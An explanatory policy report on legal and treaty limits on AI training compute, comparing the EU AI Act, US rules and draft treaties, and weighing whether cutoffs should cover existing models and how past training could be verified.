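# Limits on AI training compute: whether they should cover existing models, and how past and future training could be verified

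## What is a training compute cutoff, and which existing things could it cover?

A training compute cutoff is a legal or treaty limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and consists almost entirely of arithmetic. Engineers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Chip speeds are usually compared with that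 of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can therefore perform about 10^19 FLOP/s, whatever chips it contains.

A training compute cutoff is a limit on the amount of compute used in training, such as 10^25 FLOP. The limit applies from a set day, called the cutoff date. The term is easily confused with a model's data cutoff, which is the date its training material ends and the reason a chatbot may not know last month's news.

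By the cutoff date, companies will already have trained large models and will own the chips to train more. A rule with prospective scope covers only training done after that date, while one with retrospective scope also covers models, training runs or chips that existed before it. A model above the limit is grandfathered if the rule lets its owner keep it because it predates the cutoff. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor, an inspectorate or a rival state, must check compliance, and the rule's scope determines how much the verifier must establish about the past.

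Limits on AI development have become more politically realistic during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The same month, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange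 methods for testing models before release and to set up a channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*).

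### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists has little to measure, because nobody can test the model yet and data and code are easy to copy and hide. But the developer has to set the compute budget in advance, because chips cost money and large clusters need booking. Anyone who knows the plan can calculate the total. For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for thirty days at 40 per cent of their peak speed will perform about 10^25 operations.

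Compute also tracks capability, at least loosely. Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but practical abilities improve less evenly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early models in OpenAI's development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. A regulator can therefore use training compute to make a fair guess at a model's general level, but only a poor guess at any particular skill.

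Large training runs are also hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that a state can count and withhold, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Researchers who propose a "hardwired pause" on training argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training well beyond the scale of today's best models would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else.

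That argument is weaker for lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size, as in the example above, reaches 10^25 FLOP in a month. A much smaller data centre could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favor limiting compute over testing directly for dangerous abilities, because a test can only look for dangers that its designers have thought of. They accept that compute is only a proxy for risk, but prefer it because a limit takes effect before an unforeseen ability appears, and because two parties who disagree about what is dangerous can still agree on a number.

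### Where the link weakens

The main objection is that the number of operations used in training is becoming a less reliable guide to what the resulting model can do. This is partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, allow models as capable as those that needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit was adopted.

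A regulator can respond by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel do this whenever a new model matches the previous best on broad tests with less compute. But after each reduction, a smaller facility is enough to violate the limit, so more actors could break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten make this problem central to their analysis.

Changes in how developers train are harder to correct for. Developers used to put most of their compute into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection. Post-training is any training that follows, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A post by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in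 step-by-step reasoning and more time to reason before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though both this figure and the assumption that o1-high was built on GPT-4o are guesses. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

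Suppose a company finished training a model with 10^25 FLOP before the cutoff date, then trains it further with 10^24 FLOP after that date. If the rule counts only new operations, most of the limits now under discussion would allow the new run, and the company would have a far more capable model. Whether the count should restart at zero or continue from the old total is a question of accounting rules.

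Some gains in capability are not reflected in a model's own training compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer can also use more compute at inference, when the finished model answers questions, or connect the model to tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, owes much of its usefulness to the software around the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, relies on an assumption about pre-training that recent events have undermined.

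None of these critics shows that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to come from the developers who spend the most, and values a measure that allows comparison across companies. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute an "imperfect proxy" and recommend it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A filter that catches a harmless model only puts its developer through an unnecessary evaluation, while a ban would prevent the model from being built. The published defences of compute mostly concern filters, so they apply only partly to a cutoff.

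Several people who want a slowdown have therefore proposed measures other than compute. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He would rather block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety than cap compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His essay names no values for those thresholds. OpenAI proposed on the same day, 30 November, that the industry set limits with the help of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). These capability measures catch efficient models that fall below a compute limit. But they require at least a half-trained model to test, and they bring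 back the problem of dangers that nobody thought to test for.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on new capabilities, rather than the compute used in a single training run. An independent auditor would check the company's figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap would provide about a year of extra time.

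### The limits proposed so far

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Four specify a limit: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), the framework by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The other four focus on verification methods and do not specify one. The last column of the table gives the calculated time for 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, to reach each limit.

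| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware | Time to reach the forbidden total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 290 days |
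| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | 290 days |

The second row looks firmer in the table than in the original. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and a developer that crosses it would face closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed, which helps enforce the limit on total training compute. Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest legal cluster, at 10^19 FLOP/s, would need more than three years running nonstop at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a verifier would have time to notice a developer breaking the rule. Aguirre's higher speed limit shortens the time needed to just under four months.

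Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so comparing these numbers with existing models requires outside estimates. The usual ones are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. For 2026, the remark by the hardwired-pause researchers in Mint offers a rough guide. They think a run well beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Two hundred thousand H100-equivalents running for four months, again at 40 per cent of peak, would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer chips are faster than the H100.

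The ceilings of 10^27 are therefore probably close to the compute used in the largest runs to date, though nobody outside the companies can say whether they are above or below it. The limits of 10^24 and 10^25 are far below it. Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 10^22 is even lower than the scale at which GPT-3's developers saw the ability to do arithmetic appear.

A cutoff of 10^27 FLOP might cover only a few existing models, or none, when a treaty takes effect. At 10^24 FLOP, it would cover every leading commercial model, and the treaty's drafters would have to choose between exempting those models and ordering companies to give them up.

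### Three things that "existing compute" can mean

So far, "existing" has mostly meant existing models. "Existing compute" also includes past training runs and the chips they ran on, and a rule has to treat each differently.

A law cannot undo a finished training run, but it can count the run towards a model's total compute, attach a penalty to it, or require the developer to declare it. The verifier then has to establish what happened months or years ago on machines that have since been used for other work.

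The weights that the run produced, however, are files and remain useful. Their owner can run them for customers, copy them to another country, use them to train a smaller model, or train them further, and a rule could allow some of these uses and forbid others. Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training addresses further training. *A Narrow Path* sets no compute limit for modifications and instead calls for a licence when one increases a model's capabilities. Both provisions regulate new modifications, but the model being modified may be years old.

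Even a cutoff that applies only to future training runs has to cover existing chips, because a company could carry out a forbidden run on hardware it bought years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten, using a count by Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and they treat that stock as a separate problem from future production. A verifier can follow a new chip from the factory to the data centre, but existing chips have to enter the system mainly through a baseline declaration, the list of chips, models and past runs that each party hands over when the rule starts. The verifier then has to look for whatever the list left out.

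A single rule can thus be largely prospective for models and retrospective for chips. The hardwired pause, which more than two dozen researchers published as a working paper in October 2026, would stop the production of chips capable of training new frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run approved ones. Companies could go on using approved models that they had trained before the pause, but the plan would phase out their old training chips once the replacements were available in quantity. The rule could also restrict some existing models. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the plan, told Nautilus that the new chips could be built to run only approved models. A model that failed to win approval would then be unable to run on them, even if its developer had finished it before the pause.

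## How do laws and draft treaties treat models trained before they take effect?

The European Union's AI Act covers models released before its rules took effect, but gives companies extra time to bring them into compliance. California's law on large models also applies to earlier models, though to a lesser extent. Draft treaties to halt AI development are much stricter about new training, but two of the three described below would allow existing models to stay in use. A company can document an old model years after training it, but can't reduce the amount of compute it used.

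### The European deadline for older models

The AI Act regulates "providers", the companies that develop a model and put it on the European market under their own name. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

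The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole European market. Its provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These rules do not limit the size of the models a company may train.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking compute, since the model may exceed it with later training.

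No provider could follow that procedure for a model it had finished in 2024. The Act still applies to such models retrospectively. Under its transitional rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The delay depends on when a model reached the European market, not when it was trained. A company that trained a model in 2024 and released it in Europe in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. If it had released the same model there in September 2025, the duties would have applied immediately.

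When the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, some companies had already trained a model or were partway through training one. The Commission expected them to report any systemic-risk model they planned to release within two weeks of that date. Companies that expected trouble complying were to explain how and when they would comply. The Commission promised to give particular consideration to companies that had never released a systemic-risk model in Europe. It could not fine anyone until August 2026.

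The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so a company can avoid the rules by keeping an old model for its own research. The exclusion does not cover all internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market if its internal use of the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

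Old models also keep their later deadline if their providers continue training them. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle", and applies the August 2027 deadline to all of it. On that reading, a company could release a model in July 2025, train it much further in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. This gives companies a mild incentive to build on an old model rather than start a new one.

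The position is less clear when a different company modifies the model. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers two cases. If the original and modified versions both reached the market before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither gets extra time. These cases don't include the most likely one, a new modification of an old model. The company making that modification takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and even then the company has to document only its own changes.

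Article 111 treats high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, more leniently. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by 2 August 2030. European lawmakers could have exempted older general-purpose models in the same way, but they only gave them more time to comply.

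The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It did not change the deadline for older general-purpose models, which is still 2 August 2027 under the amended Article 111. The 10^25 presumption and the duty to notify are also unchanged, since the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The Omnibus also added a short transition for systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video. Providers of such systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the rules on marking that output.

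### When the records are missing

By August 2027, some providers will have to describe training that they finished years earlier. The compute total should be the easiest part to report, because they can reconstruct it from a few numbers. Under one of the two methods the Commission accepts, they calculate it from the number of chips, how long the chips ran and how fast. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to its model card (a short description that developers publish with a model). At half of an assumed peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

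A provider that has lost its chip logs can instead estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For some dense large language models, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text used in training). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needed about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

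The provider may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent. Its notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how it filled any gaps. With that tolerance, a provider might honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold, and skip a notification that it owed. If 10^25 were the limit above which nobody could own a model, the same margin would determine whether the provider kept its model.

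Training data is harder to reconstruct, because a company that assembled its data in 2022 had no reason to keep all the information that the published summary must include. The summary must name the crawlers that collected web pages, give the period of collection and, for larger companies, list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped.

The Commission therefore makes an exception for models released before August 2025. Their providers need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular material, if this is impossible for past actions, if some of the information about the training data is unavailable, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap in the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission's separate *General FAQ* on the data summary adds that a provider must first make its best efforts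 to find the information. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, finds the final version more explicit about what providers of older models must and need not do.

This exception suits a disclosure law, because copyright holders who lose some information at least learn that it is missing. Under a compute limit, a developer could benefit from a similar exception by losing its logs. The Commission makes no such exception for compute. A provider with incomplete records must still estimate the compute it used and document its assumptions.

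The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, does not have to accept a provider's account. It can request information, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deadline for older models has not yet passed, so it is unknown how strictly the Office will judge a claim of "disproportionate burden". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

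The provider of an older model can also argue that it does not belong among the most advanced models, even though its training exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The Commission judges this at the time of notification and expects the standard to rise as models improve. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold, but in 2027 the provider of a similar model could argue that newer systems are far more advanced. The provider would have to supply the evidence, and its duties would continue until the Commission agreed. A fixed compute limit has no such exemption, because a model's training compute never falls.

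### American rules

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first American rule based on training compute, in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe training that was under way or planned, but not runs that had already finished. They also had to report who held the weights of any model above the threshold and how those weights were protected, regardless of when the model was trained.

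California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, similarly distinguishes between companies and models. It covers any developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so a company that finished such a model in 2025 is covered. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

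A developer must publish a report on an individual model only when it deploys a new model above the threshold or substantially modifies an existing one. A model released in 2025 and left unchanged needs no report. The report covers matters such as intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, so the developer does not have to reconstruct an old training run.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will probably apply in the same way to a developer that trained a sufficiently large model before that date.

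The general threshold in these American rules, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's. GPT-4 would fall below it, whenever it was trained.

### Draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most precise rule on existing models. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Article II defines post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Treaty entered into force", so further training of existing models of any size would be subject to the lower limit as soon as the treaty took effect.

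That limit is tight. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero probably took several times as much compute, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Oddly, a developer could train a new model with nearly 10^24 FLOP, subject to monitoring, but could use only a tenth as much in a single run to further train a small model that predates the treaty.

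The draft's training article bans training runs but does not mention owning or using a model. Its article on chips distinguishes "permitted inference" from prohibited training, which suggests that the owners of existing models could keep running them. The annotations to the training article cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. That treaty listed by name the warships that each country had to scrap, whereas the training article has no such list of models.

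A training run still in progress when the treaty took effect would get no protection. A government that discovered a run above the limit would have to halt it and report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and the developer could resume only with the agency's approval. The draft does not specify when an AI counts as "created", so it is unclear whether a half-trained model would count as existing, and therefore be subject to the lower limit, or as new.

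Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would be a serious violation after the treaty took effect but not before, so a developer that broke the limit would also have a motive to backdate its model. Article IV requires reports before any new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but none on runs already finished. Without a list of the models that existed when the treaty took effect, the agency would have to rely on chip monitoring, interviews and whistleblowers to disprove a false date.

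The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, has published a fuller proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP. It describes its plan as a compromise that preserves the safe use of existing models while preventing more capable ones. People could continue to use DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), which both exceed the limit, but nobody could train their equivalents from scratch.

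Scher and colleagues say this exemption depends on governments acting soon. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a ban on training would come too late, and governments would have to control inference as well. The same would be true of a model that could automate much of AI research, because it could find ways to train better models with less compute. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on inference would be more invasive than the ones they propose. Each more capable model completed since they wrote in November 2025 makes it harder to justify exempting all existing models.

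The third draft has no exemption for existing models. Andrea Miotti, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Its members would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to a model regardless of when it was trained. The owners of DeepSeek-R1 and every larger model would have to stop using them and give them up. Their only transition period would be the sixty days between the second country's ratification and the treaty's entry into force.

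Miotti and Wasil also call for the threshold to be reviewed at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. Under a ban on possession, each reduction would outlaw existing models. If the members lowered the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, for example, it would become illegal to keep any model trained with an amount of compute between the two. The *Tentative Draft* also allows the agency to change its limits, and in an emergency its director-general could do so immediately for thirty days. But those limits apply to training runs, so a reduction would stop future runs above the new limit without affecting finished models.

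Neither Miotti and Wasil's treaty nor the training article of the *Tentative Draft* requires developers to report how much compute they used in the past. This gap is bigger in Miotti and Wasil's treaty because its ban on possession requires the verifier to know the training compute of every large model in existence, including models whose developers have never published a figure. The treaty requires governments to report the quantity and location of their advanced hardware, but a verifier cannot tell from a list of chips in use today what those chips were doing two years ago.

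### What it costs to include older models

A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and released in both Europe and the United States in July 2025 would be treated differently under each of these rules. Under the AI Act, its provider would have until August 2027 to write the documentation, assess the risks and notify the Commission. This might take considerable staff time, but the company could keep selling the model throughout. In California, the model would make its developer subject to SB 53, but the developer would have to publish a separate report on it only after modifying it substantially. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the company would lose the model and everything it had spent on training it.

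Mistakes about past training would also do much more harm under a ban on possession than under the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider that overestimates an old model's compute has to do some unnecessary paperwork and can contest the classification. Under a ban, the same error could lead a company to destroy a legal model, so a verifier would need much stronger evidence before acting. The Act's rules for older models show that governments can make companies answer for past training, but give little guidance on how to prove a past violation to a company or rival state that has strong reasons to deny it.

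| Instrument | Compute threshold or limit | Treatment of earlier models | Information owed about past training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Must comply by 2 August 2027 if on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Compute estimate, technical documentation and data summary, with gaps explained |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Reporting above 10^26 operations | Weights covered, finished runs not | Who held the weights and how they were protected |
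| California SB 53 | Duties above 10^26 operations | Developer covered; report on a model due only after a new deployment or substantial modification | No account of earlier runs |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Use apparently allowed; all further training counts as post-training | No reports on finished runs in the training article |
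| Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP | Continued use intended | Location of existing chips |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Possession and use prohibited | Quantity and location of hardware; no account of earlier runs |

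## Should a cutoff reach back to existing models?

Most proposals to limit training would let companies keep their existing models, although Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would ban possession of any model above its threshold. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends destroying the weights of the most capable existing models. In nuclear arms control, diplomats have long disagreed over whether a ban on producing bomb material should also cover the stocks that states already hold. Both sides of the AI debate borrow arguments from nuclear arms control, but some of them fit AI models poorly.

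### The case for leaving existing models alone

A cutoff needs the consent of governments whose companies earn money from large models. Lifland and colleagues, who want to slow new development in the United States, expect companies to use some of the chips freed from training to serve existing models to customers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, Aaron Scher concedes that the market for AI is much larger than the markets in the cases he uses as precedents. Shutting down products that people already pay for would add to the cost of a cutoff from the first day.

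Armed forces may be even less willing than companies to give up a working model. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that states will restrain a technology they associate with survival, influence and military advantage. That objection applies to any pause, but it is stronger when states would have to give up a model already in use than when they would have to agree not to build a new one.

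A state might still give up a model out of self-interest. Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. But a government would give up a model for this reason only if it believed that particular model was close to being that dangerous, and few governments would believe this of a model their own civil servants use for routine work such as drafting letters.

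A cutoff would be hard to apply to existing models whose weights have been published, because no treaty can recall every downloaded copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the broader point that trained models are software, which companies have a commercial reason to spread, while a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium that few can obtain.

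*AI Breakout Time* accepts that limit but argues that the most capable models are not open. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on servers they control, and customers only send requests. Destroying those weights would push everyone back to the best open model, which the essay estimates is six to eight months behind. It would also end distillation from the destroyed models, which lets competitors cheaply get within a generation or two of the leaders.

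A complete rollback would add a modest six to eight months. The essay's guess is that developers are one to two years from AI that can improve itself without human help, so the total would be 18 to 32 months at the current pace. The essay calls for at least two to three years, so a rollback might fall short unless governments also restricted chips. An inspector who watched a company delete its files also could not prove that no other copy existed.

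A retroactive ban also seems unfair. A company that trained a large model before any limit existed broke no rule, and most legal systems forbid punishing an act that was legal at the time. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally bind a state for acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force.

These principles protect past acts, but possession of a model continues after the cutoff date. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliged its members to destroy stockpiles they had produced before it bound them. That precedent comes from arms control and involves objects that inspectors could count and burn, but it shows that states can outlaw something they used to make legally. They may have to compensate the owners, as the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use. The legal objection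 is therefore strongest against penalties for old training runs, and is mostly about compensation when the government orders a developer to stop using a model.

Existing models are also better understood than future ones. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to stop before training the next model. Testers and users have at least seen some of what a finished model can do. But Scher and colleagues also say nobody can be certain why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Public experience doesn't help with models a company has kept for internal use.

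The last argument for applying a cutoff only to future models comes from arms control. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this history to warn that opponents of an AI agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

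Daley is writing about future training runs, but past runs would give such opponents more material, since any cluster with incomplete logs from 2023 could have hosted an undeclared run. If records cannot support an audit of past training, a rule that depends on one could discredit the checks on new training as well. However, exempting past training also has drawbacks. The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing to continue for decades, and a cutoff covering only new training would not stop one state from suspecting that another had a large model in reserve.

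### The case for reaching back

*AI Breakout Time* argues that researchers now use existing models to fine-tune systems, improve training methods and explore new ideas, so each better model shortens the time needed to develop the next one. Owning 25 pounds of enriched uranium, by contrast, does not make the next 25 pounds quicker to enrich. The comparison with arms control can therefore mislead in the other direction, by making existing models look less dangerous than they are.

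The essay bases its solution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. An AI pause would similarly permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The essay defines these as full self-improvement or the ability to help carry out biological attacks. It proposes such a long period because its estimates are rough. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to react.

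On this basis, the essay recommends destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The recommendation rests on what it calls a "gut instinct", and it concedes that a pause could permit GPT-6, with less room for error. It adds that a pause that allows GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allows only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If so, governments could instead get the same protection by cutting the number of chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file.

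Another complaint is that a rule covering only future models would preserve the leader's advantage. The argument comes largely from arms control, where states without a stockpile object to a production ban that lets others keep theirs. In AI, people on each side can suspect that a limit favours the other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development but only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. It objects that this treats the talks as an arms control negotiation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, sees the opposite danger, that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

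Daley explains that a state that expects to fall behind would welcome an agreement that gives it warning of the other's progress, but a state with a large and durable lead has little reason to join. By the same logic, a rule that leaves the lead intact might discourage the weaker state from joining, and the stronger state might stay out if the rule erased its lead.

AI Frontiers suggests that an AI freeze may be easier to accept than a nuclear one. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so a country without one lacks that advantage entirely. The value of AI varies with performance, and a country with a weaker model still gets much of the benefit. It acknowledges that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its owner a lasting advantage. *AI Breakout Time* mentions the option of letting laggards catch up with the leader while nobody goes further. That would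 be fairer, but it would permit new training far above a limit of 10^25 FLOP and spread the most capable models more widely.

A future-only rule would also leave companies free to improve their existing models, unless it counted post-training of the kind that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Even under a complete ban on further training, models could gain abilities. Daley notes that giving a reasoning model more compute while it answers can add capabilities without a new training run. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, warns that better methods of running models could "drastically change" what existing ones can do, and suggests banning publication of such methods. But these methods would also improve new models below the limit, so removing existing models would solve only part of the problem.

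Exempting models finished before the cutoff would also give every developer a reason to train as large a model as possible in the time left. A cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, can perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in sixty days. The resulting model would be unusually valuable because nobody could legally build its equal after the cutoff, whereas ordinarily a better one would replace it within a year or two. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession would remove this incentive.

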